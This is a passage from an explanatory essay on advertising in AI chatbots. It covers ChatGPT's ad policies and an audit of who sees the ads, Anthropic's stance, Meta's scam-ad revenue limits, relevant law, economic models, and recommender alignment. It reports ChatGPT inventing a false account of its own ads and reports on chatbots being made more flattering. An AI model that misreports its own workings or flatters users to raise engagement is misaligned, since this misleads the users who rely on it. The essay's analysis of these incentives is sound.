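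OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on 20 November, distinguishes conversations that are sensitive for the user from those that could embarrass an advertiser. *Ads in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page for advertisers, says that some advertisers can also submit "negative phrases" to avoid particular placements. A clothing brand could presumably use these to keep its ads away from discussions of sweatshops.

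### Limits by subject

Topic exclusions are hard limits, since no bid can buy a place in an excluded conversation. But they depend on the subject of the conversation, not on an estimate of how the ad would affect the reader. A man who asks ChatGPT how to get through the month without money should see no loan ad. If he asks the next day for a cheap phone, an ad offering one on expensive credit could harm him just as much, but the exclusion would not apply because the conversation is about phones.

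The exclusions can also block ads that would help. The question about shoes for bad knees might count as personal health, so the man wouldn't see an ad for the insole that would stop his pain. An operator might keep the exclusions anyway, because it can't tell a good insole from a useless one.

Someone also has to decide which topics are sensitive, or train a system to do it. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how a language model could reliably recognise sensitive topics among the billions of personal questions it receives. Even a good system would miss many of them. If one conversation in ten is sensitive and the system recognises 95% of those, it misses 500,000 sensitive conversations in every 100 million conversations overall.

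A rule about where ads may appear would not by itself stop sensitive conversations from influencing later ads. If the ad system uses past chats, something a woman wrote about her divorce on Monday could influence the ad beside her question about curtains on Thursday. To prevent this, the operator would also need to keep sensitive conversations out of the data the ad system uses.

### Who saw the ads

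*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in October, describes a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans. This appears to be the study that the three published with Ro Encarnación in August as *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*. An article in the marketing publication Communicate, *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, describes the study's method and results.

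The researchers used a "sock puppet audit", in which invented accounts stand in for real users. They created 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics. With 335 prompts, they held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or slightly under three ads per hundred conversations. Retailers and information-sector companies accounted for about 57% of the ads. Most ads promoted a company in general instead of a single product, and all were "clearly separated from the LLM's response text".

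Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. For each additional $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing an ad were multiplied by 0.98. Over a difference of $50,000, that compounds to

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36,

so the odds for the richer account would be about a third of those for the poorer one. Because the published ratio is rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.47, before counting the uncertainty of the estimate itself.

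The researchers found no significant relationship between race and ads, but they caution that their sample was too small to settle this. The income result also rests on a small sample, because income varied only between the 91 accounts, and more conversations per account don't add to that number. OpenAI also introduced ads gradually. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* reported in February that only some eligible users were in the test. If several poorer accounts happened to enter it early, they would have received more ads for reasons unrelated to income.

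The study can't show why the difference arose. The simulated users may have had different kinds of conversations, advertisers may have targeted certain areas, or some audiences may have been worth more in the auction. The study also counted ads without measuring their effects, so it doesn't show that poorer users were worse off. The gap is probably wider among real users, because people who can afford Plus see no ads.

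### Pressure on the answers without any bids

Separating ads from answers doesn't remove the operator's interest in what the answers lead to. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of the system that writes answers. Version A settles a shopping question in three replies, while version B takes four because it asks a follow-up question. If a quarter of replies carry an ad and each display earns a cent, A earns 0.75 cents per conversation and B earns 1 cent. A company that keeps the version with the higher revenue will choose B, although neither version has any information about advertisers. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, selecting the most successful learners likewise brought back an incentive that the training had excluded.

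The pressure can also affect what an answer contains. Alex Yip, of the analytics company AppsFlyer, told AdExchanger that people may not want the sponsored product if the chatbot has already given them the best options and prices. An answer that leaves the choice open could therefore bring more clicks to the ad below it than one that identifies the best option. An answer that turns a question about sore knees into a discussion of what to buy could also bring more clicks.

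OpenAI has promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." This rules out optimizing for longer conversations, but not for more commercial ones. OpenAI also says it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. That promise covers both, but an outsider would find it much harder to tell whether OpenAI had broken it.

### What Anthropic and a former OpenAI researcher say

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is expensive to run for hundreds of millions of users, and that advertising lets people who pay little or nothing use better models with fewer limits. The company also expects ads to help users discover products and small businesses find customers.

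Anthropic decided against ads in its chatbot, Claude. Its post *Claude is a space to think* says that there are many good places for advertising, but "A conversation with Claude is not one of them." It gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and surroundings, while one funded by ads would also have reason to consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale.

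Anthropic also rejects separate, labelled ads. It argues that they "introduce an incentive to optimize for engagement", even though the most useful conversation may be a short one, and that companies have tended to expand advertising once they depend on it. Anthropic bases this argument on incentives and the history of other products, and offers no measurements of how labelled ads affect a chatbot's answers. It also competes with OpenAI for subscribers, so it benefits if people see ads as a reason to leave ChatGPT. Anthropic calls its decision "a choice with tradeoffs" and says it would explain its reasons if it had to revisit that decision.

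Zoë Hitzig, who had worked on safety policies and pricing at OpenAI for two years, resigned on the day the US test began (SiliconANGLE, 2026). She explained why in a *New York Times* essay, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. She writes that people have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden purpose. She doesn't object to advertising itself, but she worries that ads based on those conversations could manipulate people in ways nobody yet understands.

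Hitzig believed the first version of the ads would "probably follow" the principles OpenAI had promised. She doubted that later versions would, because advertising gives OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules". She pointed to Facebook, which once let users vote on policy changes and later abolished the votes. She also cited reports that OpenAI was already trying to increase its daily users, probably by making ChatGPT more flattering.

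The evidence so far fits Hitzig's prediction about the first version, since the August audit found the ads clearly separate from the answers. OpenAI loosened its rules on health and finance within six months, but it had said from the start that it would expand into sensitive areas, and these changes don't affect how ChatGPT writes its answers. They would support Hitzig's larger claim only if OpenAI went on to weaken the separation between ads and answers.

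Hitzig also points out that Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, so Anthropic's decision doesn't show how to fund a free service at that scale. She proposes other ways to fund one, such as a surcharge on businesses that use AI in place of employees.

### Google, Microsoft and paid results from outside tools

Google keeps ads less separate in AI Overviews, the summaries it writes above its ordinary search results. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* reports that, as of May 2026, ads could appear above and below a summary and, in some countries, inside it. Google chooses them with its existing auction. Maier and colleagues note that Google introduced these ads on computers in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by December. In *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, Goldman (2026) reported in January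 that Google had no current plans for ads in its chatbot, Gemini.

Many smaller companies also sell ads in chatbots. *Ads for Agents* (2026) lists 173 advertising networks for AI assistants and agents, though some have since closed. The list includes Microsoft's network for ads in its assistant Copilot, and start-ups run most of the others.

*Ads for Agents* also describes how ads can get into an assistant's answers despite this separation. Assistants increasingly call outside tools, for instance to search for hotels, through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The company that runs such a tool can add sponsored listings, or affiliate links that earn it a commission, to the results. The assistant then reads this paid content as material for its answer, so its operator can pass on other companies' ads even if it keeps its own separate or runs none.

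The researchers called 355,460 tools and got usable results from 214,186 of them. They checked the ads they found for a sponsored label, the advertiser's name, the reason for choosing the ad, the commercial relationship, and a clear separation from unpaid results. No ad had all five, and only four ads had four of them. Tools that put the ad in its own data field disclosed an average of three, compared with 1.17 for those that marked it only in the text. The study examined what tools send to assistants, so it doesn't show how often assistants keep the label in the answer the user reads. Operators could require tools to put paid results in a separate field, then either remove them or show them as ads.

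### What an outsider could check

ChatGPT is not a reliable source of information about its own ads. When a reporter from AdExchanger asked it why no ads had appeared, it replied that ads were shown only on phones and drew up a chart. OpenAI confirmed that the claim was false.

Researchers could compare answers with ads on and off, since Free users have been able to opt out of ads. They would create many free accounts, turn ads off in a randomly chosen half, send the same questions from every account and count how often the answers recommend brands that advertise. Comparing free accounts with paid ones would be less reliable, because subscribers may get a different model.

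If ChatGPT normally recommends a certain brand in 20% of answers, the number of answers needed in each group to detect a change of δ is

n = 2 × 2.8² × 0.2 × 0.8 / δ².

Detecting a change of five percentage points requires about 1,000 answers per group, and detecting a change of one point requires about 25,000. Answers from the same account tend to resemble one another, so the number needed would be higher. The August audit included more than 127,000 conversations, so a test of this size is feasible.

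Such a test would catch an operator that adds sponsors' names to the model's instructions for accounts with ads. It would miss any bias from training, because accounts with and without ads use the same model. The NYU Stern center argues that users can't check for such bias without access to the training data and methods.

Researchers outside the company could get some evidence by following brands over time. *CHO-Bench* (2026) draws on public libraries of ads that people have seen in ChatGPT, and one of its datasets links 883 ads to 109 queries. Researchers could use such records to see when a brand starts to advertise and whether it is then recommended more often than similar brands that don't advertise. A rise would still be ambiguous, since companies often advertise when they launch a product, and reviews of the new product could change the answers for legitimate reasons.

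An independent auditor with access to OpenAI's systems could find out much more. The auditor could check logs to see exactly what text the answering system received and whether any of it came from the ad system, and check training records to see whether clicks or revenue were part of the reward. The auditor would also need the results of past tests comparing versions, and the reasons for each choice, to find out whether OpenAI had kept a version because it brought in more advertising money.

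Hitzig proposes a board with binding powers, made up of independent experts and users' representatives. It would decide which conversations OpenAI may use for ad targeting, which policy changes count as important and what OpenAI must tell users. The board would also need the right to inspect how OpenAI trains and selects the system that writes the answers, to verify that ads don't influence them.

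## The company's reasons to protect or neglect its users

An auditor or an independent board could check whether a company keeps its promises about ads. But the company would still decide how much money to give up for its users, which in a well-designed agent means choosing the exchange rate λ.

Even a company that cares only about profit has some reason to set λ above zero. Suppose the loan ad from the three-ad example does 9 cents of harm, and the company expects to lose 0.9 cents later because some borrowers leave, complain in public or sue. That loss is a tenth of the harm, so the company will behave as if λ were 0.1. This is too low to change the agent's choice in that example, because it keeps choosing the loan until λ reaches about 0.24. Losing users is part of the company's cost, but the experiments on ad load suggest that this part is often small. Subscriptions, competition, reputation,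 taxes and law can increase the cost.

### The case for advertising

Advertising lets people use a service without paying for it. A subscription of $20 a month takes 1.2% of a yearly income of $20,000 but 0.2% of an income of $120,000. Advertisers tend to pay more to reach people who spend more, so richer users may in effect fund part of the service for poorer ones.

Judging by the Facebook experiment by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, if Facebook replaced its ads with a fee, a typical user who couldn't pay it would lose about ten times as much as they plausibly lose from the ads.

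Ads can also help people buy better things. An insole that would stop a man's knee pain does him no good if he never hears of it. New sellers probably gain the most from ads, as Sahni and Zhang's search-engine experiment suggested. Without ads, shoppers would probably rely more on brands they already know.

This case is strong when users can judge how bad the ads are for them. Someone who finds an ad boring can decide whether the free service is worth the boredom. But she can't judge an ad that misleads her without her noticing, and the Facebook experiment could easily miss such harm too.

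### Users who trust ads too much

*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that offers entertainment and shows ads for a product that suits some users and not others. Each ad gives a user a hint about whether the product suits her. "Sophisticated" users know how often an ad makes an unsuitable product look good. "Naive" users underestimate how often this happens, perhaps because they don't realise how closely the ads are tailored to them.

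Suppose the product is a face cream that suits half of all users. The ad looks promising to 60% of the people it suits and to 40% of the others. A sophisticated user who finds the ad promising puts the chance that the cream suits her at 60%, and one who doesn't puts it at 40%. Half of all users find the ad promising, so the average estimate stays at 50%. A naive user thinks the ad looks promising to only 20% of the people the cream doesn't suit. Her estimate rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75% if she finds the ad promising and falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 33% if she doesn't, for an average of 54%. The ad therefore increases total demand only among naive users, and the seller has no reason to pay to reach anyone else.

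Suppose a user who thinks the chance is π buys 10π − p jars a year when the price is p dollars. The cream costs nothing to make, so without ads the seller charges $2.50. If half of all users are naive and see the ad, the most profitable price rises to about $2.60. The table shows what the cream is worth to an average user each year, minus what she pays.

| | Sophisticated user | Naive user |
|---|---|---|
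| No ads, price $2.50 | $3.13 | $3.13 |
| Everyone sees the ad, price still $2.50 | $3.63 | $2.95 |
| Only naive users see the ad, price $2.60 | $2.87 | $2.70 |

The ad helps sophisticated users, who read it correctly, and hurts naive users, who don't. Acemoglu and his co-authors find that a planner who wanted the best outcome for users would show some ads to both groups, but no more to naive users than to sophisticated ones. In the market, only naive users end up seeing ads. Sophisticated users still lose, because naive users' demand pushes up the price of the advertised cream.

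The platform's choice depends on which plans it can offer. In the example, the ads raise the seller's profit by $1.06 for each naive user, or 53 cents averaged over everyone, and the platform can charge the seller that full amount. Suppose users would pay 80 cents to subscribe to the entertainment. If the platform has to choose between ads and subscriptions, it chooses subscriptions, because 80 cents from everyone is more than an average of 53 cents. If it can offer both, it sells subscriptions to sophisticated users and shows ads to naive users, earning $1.06 from each naive user instead of 80 cents. An option to pay for an ad-free plan can therefore leave the remaining users with more ads, because the platform no longer risks losing the people who dislike them.

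Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when a platform relies on ads in this way, both groups are worse off than if the platform didn't exist. The result depends on the platform being a monopoly that takes all the value of its entertainment through fees or ads. Facebook's users seem to keep much of that value, so the result is probably too pessimistic for real platforms.

Competition between platforms only partly protects users. Two competing platforms push each other's subscription fees down to zero. If the ads are informative enough, both platforms then earn their revenue from advertising. They show naive users fewer ads than a monopoly would, but still more than is good for them, because naive users overrate what they learn from ads. Ads also weaken price competition between sellers. Two sellers of identical creams would normally undercut each other until the price equalled the cost, but ads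 give users different opinions about which cream is better, so each seller can charge more.

The model sorts users by how well they understand ads, not by income, so it applies only indirectly to people who can't afford the subscription. A sophisticated user who couldn't afford it would have to choose between no service and a plan with too many ads to be worth her time. Either way, she would pay more for the cream. A naive user who couldn't afford it would take the plan with ads and think it was a good deal.

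### A chatbot with several plans

The users in Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, judge the service correctly, but a single company designs every plan. It chooses the quality q of the chatbot's answers, the amount of advertising α from 0 to 1, and the price. A user who places a value θ on quality gets a benefit of

θ × q × (1 − δα) − price.

Here δ is the share of the answers' usefulness that users lose when advertising is at its maximum. They might lose it because a sponsor influences an answer, or because they tell the chatbot less when they expect it to use the information for ads. Values of θ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Quality costs the company q²/2 per user, and advertising earns

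a × q × α + r × (α − α²/2).

The first term represents the assumption that better answers make ads more valuable, for instance because the company better understands what the user wants to buy.

With subscriptions alone, the company offers useful service only to the upper half of users. It could serve the others at a profit, but a good cheap plan would tempt premium subscribers to switch, and the company would have to lower the premium price to keep them. Advertising changes this calculation because a better cheap plan also earns more from ads. With values that the researchers use in one illustration (δ = 0.6, a = 0.2, r = 0.15), their formulas give these results:

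| Users, by how much they value quality | Plan when the company adds ads | Compared with subscriptions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | Maximum ads, no useful service | No change |
| Next 42% | Maximum ads, some useful service | Better off |
| Next 18% | Fewer ads, lower quality than before | Worse off |
| Top 15% | No ads, same quality, higher price | Worse off |

The premium users lose even though their service has not changed. Ads make the middle plans a worse alternative, so the company can raise the premium price by about 5%, for example from $20 to $21. Users' total benefit falls by about a sixth in this illustration, while the company's profit rises by more than users lose.

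Advertising therefore widens access, but not necessarily to people who can't pay. In the model, the useful plans with maximum ads still have a small price, about 80 cents for the median user if the premium plan costs $21. Someone who can pay nothing gets only the bottom layer, which has ads and no useful service. A useful plan becomes free only if better answers raise ad revenue enough. In this illustration, *a* would have to be more than 0.4, twice the assumed value. ChatGPT's free plan is clearly useful, so either better answers raise ad revenue more than the illustration assumes or OpenAI has other reasons to offer the plan, such as attracting future subscribers.

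The paper also studies a legal limit on advertising. With δ = 0.9, a = 0.5 and r = 0.18, users' total benefit is 0.032 without a limit, 0.042 with a complete ban and 0.049 with a limit at 78% of the maximum. Under this limit, the company spends less on quality for users near the bottom, but ads spoil less of it. For a user with θ = 0.25, quality falls from 0.45 to 0.24, but the part she can use rises from 0.045 to 0.072, compared with zero under a ban.

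Even a moderate limit can lower the total benefit. Slightly tightening the limit would do so in the first illustration, where some users already get no useful service. Ji and colleagues find that cheaper computing is a safer improvement because it leads the company to offer better answers and fewer ads, and leaves no user worse off.

These figures include only the loss from worse answers, so they leave out the harm to a user the chatbot steers into a ruinous loan.

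### Meta's limit on lost revenue

In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters used internal documents to describe how Meta weighed serious harm against revenue (reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It estimated that users saw 15 billion scam ads with clear signs of fraud every day.

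According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. If Meta could only ban an advertiser or do nothing, this threshold would imply that it considered one wrongful ban as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in place. But Meta could also charge suspected fraudsters more in its auctions. These "penalty bids" resemble the auctions that charge for harm and share a drawback with them, because Meta keeps the extra money when a suspected fraudster wins anyway.

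A document from February 2025 said that the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million, in the first half of the year. Another document put revenue from scam ads with a "higher legal risk" at $3.5 billion every six months. Even if the team had given up the full $135 million, all of it from those ads, it would have removed only about 4% of that revenue.

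Under a limit on lost revenue like Meta's, a company stops removing ads once it reaches the limit, however harmful the remaining ads are. If it used a fixed exchange rate λ between harm and revenue instead, it would remove every ad whose harm is large enough compared with its payment.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view". He called the 10% estimate rough and said it included many legitimate ads, but did not give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. In Meta's tests, penalty bids reduced scam reports and slightly reduced ad revenue, which suggests the company did give up some money.

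Reuters saw only some of Meta's documents, so it can't tell whether managers treated the limit as binding. But the manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Meta also planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods gradually, from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027.

The documents also show that in 2022 Meta told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and big brands, because these scams could upset public figures and advertisers. A year later, safety staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of users' valid reports about scam messages. Meta's concern for its reputation seems to have protected influential people better than ordinary users.

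Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, much less than the $7 billion a year it earned from the riskier scam ads. It chose to focus on countries where it feared regulators would act soon. Stone denied that Meta acted only when forced to. If the documents are right, the law influenced the company, but the fines were too small and too distant to change its policy everywhere.

A second Reuters investigation, published in December 2025, suggests Meta could have moved faster. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said Meta had always meant the team to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

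### United States law on deceptive and hidden advertising

The main American law here is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers, including by leaving something out, about something that matters to their decision. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

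The FTC's guides on endorsements apply the ban on deception to paid recommendations. An endorser who has been paid by the seller should disclose the payment clearly if it would affect how much weight people give the recommendation, unless people already expect it. A chatbot that recommends a shoe because the shoe's maker has paid, and hides the payment, is therefore a fairly clear target for enforcement. The guides aren't binding law, so the FTC would have to show that the practice violated Section 5.

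These rules do less about honest ads for harmful products. A lender that states its interest rate correctly deceives no one, and unfairness is harder to prove than deception. American law also largely protects platforms from liability for content that others supply, including many ads. This protection is probably weaker when a company's own chatbot writes the sales pitch, which would give the company more reason to be careful about sponsored advice than about banner ads.

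### Senator Markey's letters and bill

In January 2026, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven AI companies about advertising in chatbots. According to his office, he warned that such ads "could be woven directly into the flow of the conversation". He also asked about the companies' plans and safeguards, but a senator's letters can't force a company to change.

In March, Senator Markey introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which his office summarised as a ban on chatbot ads to minors, among other measures. The substitute text for the committee vote, in the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), applies to a company that knows, or should know from the circumstances, that a user is under 18. The company could not set up its chatbot to advertise to that user. The chatbot also could not recommend a product if a financial connection between the company and the seller materially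 affected the "weight or credibility" of the recommendation.

That wording resembles the FTC's guides, but the bill would prohibit such recommendations to minors instead of requiring disclosure. This difference matters because labels and a warning had little effect in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. However, the bill's rule on recommendations may not apply if an outside tool, such as a hotel search tool, collects the commission and the chatbot's company gets nothing.

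The substitute would also stop companies from building profiles of minors and from rewarding minors for time spent with a chatbot. The FTC could enforce these provisions like its own rules, which usually allow it to seek fines for a first violation if the company knew or should have known it was breaking the rule. State attorneys general could sue for damages, but individual users could not, because the committee removed their right to sue, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the bill.

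The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 5 August with several further amendments, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* reports. Later that month, FastDemocracy's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, listed no vote by the full Senate or the House. If the bill passes, it will protect only minors, whom OpenAI already excludes from ads in ChatGPT. It would make that policy a legal duty but give no new protection to adults, such as a 40-year-old man with debts.

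### European rules

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label each ad, name the advertiser and whoever paid for it, and explain the main criteria for showing it to a particular user. Platforms may not target ads with profiles based on sensitive data such as health, religion or political opinions. If they are reasonably certain that a user is a minor, they may not target ads with any profile of that user. They can still show minors ads chosen without a profile, such as a game company's ad beside a video about games.

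It is less clear how these duties apply to chatbots. They cover "online platforms", which store information for users and spread it to the public, and a chatbot that answers one person privately doesn't obviously fit that definition. An older EU law on unfair commercial practices may fit better. It prohibits hiding that a company has paid for a higher place in search results, and a chatbot's list of recommended shoes could reasonably count as search results.

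Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that cause such harm by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher.

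Both bans apply to a system's effects as well as its aims, so they can cover agents that learn tactics nobody asked for. But most advertising falls outside them. According to the Act's introduction, ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. The chatbots in the book experiment strongly influenced people's choices, but getting a free novel that one likes a little less is not significant harm. A chatbot that steered people in financial trouble towards ruinous loans would come much closer to that threshold.

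The European Commission has planned another law, the Digital Fairness Act, against manipulative interfaces, addictive design and personalisation that exploits people's weaknesses. It could cover harms too small for the AI Act, such as when a game's daily rewards keep someone playing for months. The Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026 in its work programme. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so companies are unlikely to face new duties for some years.

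### A tax on digital advertising

A government could also make advertising less profitable by taxing it. Maryland passed a tax on digital advertising in 2021, with rates from 2.5% to 10% depending on the company's size. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a tax on digital ad revenue can leave consumers better off, because it makes subscriptions more attractive to the platform. In the face cream example, a platform that can offer both plans prefers $1.06 in advertising money from a naive user to a $1 subscription. After a 10% tax, it keeps about 96 cents of the advertising money, so it offers her the subscription instead.

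A tax can also change which ads an agent picks. At a tax rate t, the agent's score becomes

(1 − t) × payment + λ × estimated well-being effect,

which ranks the ads as if λ had risen to λ / (1 − t). With λ = 0.2, a tax of slightly more than 15% would make the agent choose the phone game over the loan. But if the company doesn't care about users at all, λ stays at zero and the tax doesn't change the ranking.

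Such a tax would also burden useful ads and the free services they fund. A naive user who can't afford the $1 subscription would lose the entertainment. In the first illustration of the model by Ji and colleagues, a 10% tax would reduce a from 0.2 to 0.18 and raise the share of users without useful service from 25% to 27.5%. A tax that rose with the number of ads per user would avoid some of this damage by sparing light advertising, but it would still tax an ad for a ruinous loan the same as an ad for an insole that works.

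### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and many financial advisers have a legal duty to put their clients' interests first. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued that companies should owe a similar duty of loyalty to people who trust them with their personal data. The duty would forbid companies to use the data, or design their products, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests.

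Under this duty, a chatbot that knew a man had bad knees could not recommend a sponsor's shoe if it had reason to think another would suit him better. A labelled ad below the answer might still be legal, but probably not if the company had used what he said about his debts to show him an ad for a ruinous loan. For an agent that chooses ads, the duty would work like a hard limit on ads it expects to leave the user worse off. It would also require a chatbot to put its user's interests ahead of its operator's when the two conflict.

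Lina Khan, who later led the FTC, and David Pozen objected in 2019 to an earlier proposal of this kind. The directors of an American company already have duties to the company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argued that if the company makes its money from ads that users would be better off without, it can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Courts would have to weaken the duty to users until it changed little, or use it to forbid the business model.

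Supporters can reply that a company may not break the law to serve its shareholders, so a clear legal duty to users would come first. But judges would still have to decide what is in a user's best interests. They could probably agree about the ruinous loan. They would disagree, as the philosophers do, about the woman who enjoyed a puzzle game for three months and then regretted it, and might well leave that decision to the company.

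## What these systems show about value alignment

Anyone who trains an AI system to serve people has to decide what is good for them, as a judge does when enforcing a duty of loyalty. Some researchers think recommender systems, including those that choose ads, are a good place to work on this problem.

### Recommenders as a test case

*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (Vendrov and Nixon, 2019) made this case to effective altruists, who look for the most useful ways to do good. Companies have thousands of engineers tuning recommenders to raise clicks, time spent and daily users, which are easy to measure but only weakly related to what users care about. In the general alignment problem, a strong optimiser likewise pursues a poor substitute for the real goal.

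Their main argument was that the methods could carry over to more capable AI. A recommender that helped someone "become more physically fit" would have to understand goals stated in ordinary language, learn from a small amount of careful feedback and explain its choices. It would also have to withstand constant attempts by marketers and intelligence agencies to manipulate it. Because recommenders have so many users, researchers would soon find out which methods work.

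Vendrov and Nixon also estimated the benefits. They assumed that people spend 2.4 billion hours a day with recommenders, or 100 million years of human time per year. They guessed that better recommendations would make that time 1% better, which would be worth a million years of healthy life annually. They also guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1% to 10% of the alignment problem for AI with general human-level abilities. Vendrov wrote that he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything.

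### Doubts about the harm and the carry-over

In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that there was a major problem with recommenders to solve. The post had cited four links as evidence that they damage relationships, reduce cognitive capacity and cause political radicalisation. Two led to news articles and one to a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm. The fourth was about phones, and Shah pointed out that email could just as easily be responsible. In 2021, the authors added a note to the post conceding that the evidence was "quite weak and speculative".

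One of them still thought that some changes, such as ranking items by users' considered judgements, would help even if recommenders did no particular harm. Shah replied that without a specific problem to fix, it is hard to tell whether a change will help or hurt. A model trained on a few thousand considered judgements might give high scores to something terrible that wasn't in the data. Or users might reject everything that was merely fun when asked for their judgements, then stop using the service because it had become dull.

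The objection about evidence is weaker for fraudulent ads than for feeds, because fraudulent ads do specific, recognisable harm and Meta estimated in its own documents how many its users saw. For ordinary ads, Shah's caution seems right, since the average effects in the best experiments were too small to distinguish from zero.

Shah also doubted that the lessons would carry over. He considers deliberate planning in unfamiliar situations a core feature of the alignment problem, and he said recommenders don't do it. One author answered that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning can find new sequences of actions. Shah asked how anyone knew this, since most such systems seem to repeat what worked in the past. Nobody has yet shown that a deployed ad system found a long-term plan to change its users' wants. But the gap between ad systems and the AI Shah described has narrowed since 2019,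 because a chatbot that sells books composes a new argument for each customer.

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender raised the more practical problem of how to measure alignment. The engineer argued that people surely prefer Netflix's suggestions to random films, so the system was already aligned in that basic sense. Another commenter proposed a minimal standard, that users should be better off because the recommender exists. A holdout group can test this, but only after the operator chooses what to measure. A later commenter, probably the same engineer, noted that people say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. If a service gave them the documentaries and more of them cancelled, it would be unclear what they really wanted.

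### Three failures with one name

People use "misalignment" for several failures. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment (whether an AI system achieves its operator's goals) from social alignment (how it affects everyone else). In their view, direct problems mainly call for more robust engineering, while social problems also require rules and institutions because they typically come from conflicts between one party's goals and the group's. Even when the operator means well, alignment can also fail because the user's own wants are unclear or the agent has changed them.

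The ads for the loan, the phone game and the running shoes illustrate all three. Suppose the operator chose λ = 0.5, but the agent estimates the loan's harm at 2 cents instead of 9. The loan then scores 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 4 and beats the game's 2.75. The agent has failed to do what its operator wanted, and a better estimate would fix the problem.

Suppose the estimates are perfect, but the operator has chosen λ = 0.2. The loan scores higher, 3.2 to 2.9, and the agent does what the operator wants at the borrower's expense. Better engineering won't change the operator's choice, although accurate estimates would help a regulator object to it.

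Finally, suppose λ = 1 and the game changes what the user wants. Its effect on her is −0.5 cents if we judge by her earlier wants and +1.5 cents if we judge by her later ones, so the game scores 2.5 or 4.5, while the shoes score 3. Engineers can detect the change in her wants, but they can't determine which score to use from any amount of data.

This distinction helps with another dispute in the comments on Vendrov and Nixon's post. One commenter wrote, "This is not a research problem, it's a coordination / political problem", because the algorithms already maximise engagement as their creators intended. Elsewhere in the comments, a writer who was apparently Vendrov or Nixon replied that the lack of research was the bigger obstacle, because most companies would start to optimise a well-tested measure of value to users if they had one, even if doing so somewhat reduced short-term growth or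 revenue.

Google halved the ad load on mobile search once it could measure ads blindness, users' learned habit of ignoring ads, though this also served its own revenue. Meta knew roughly how much it earned from scam ads and, according to its documents, still limited how much money it would lose by fighting them. A better measure seems to be enough when the operator has been harming itself by mistake, but when it profits from harming users, someone also has to change its incentives.

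### What happens to values left out of the objective

Even an operator that wants to protect its users can't list everything they care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens to the things the operator leaves out. In the paper's model, a person values several features of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. The robot keeps improving that objective for as long as it can. The features compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.

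Their example is a recommender whose designer cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. The total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, which the model represents by requiring that the squares of the four add up to no more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. In this illustration, the starting values are invented and the two features in each pair change together:

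| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
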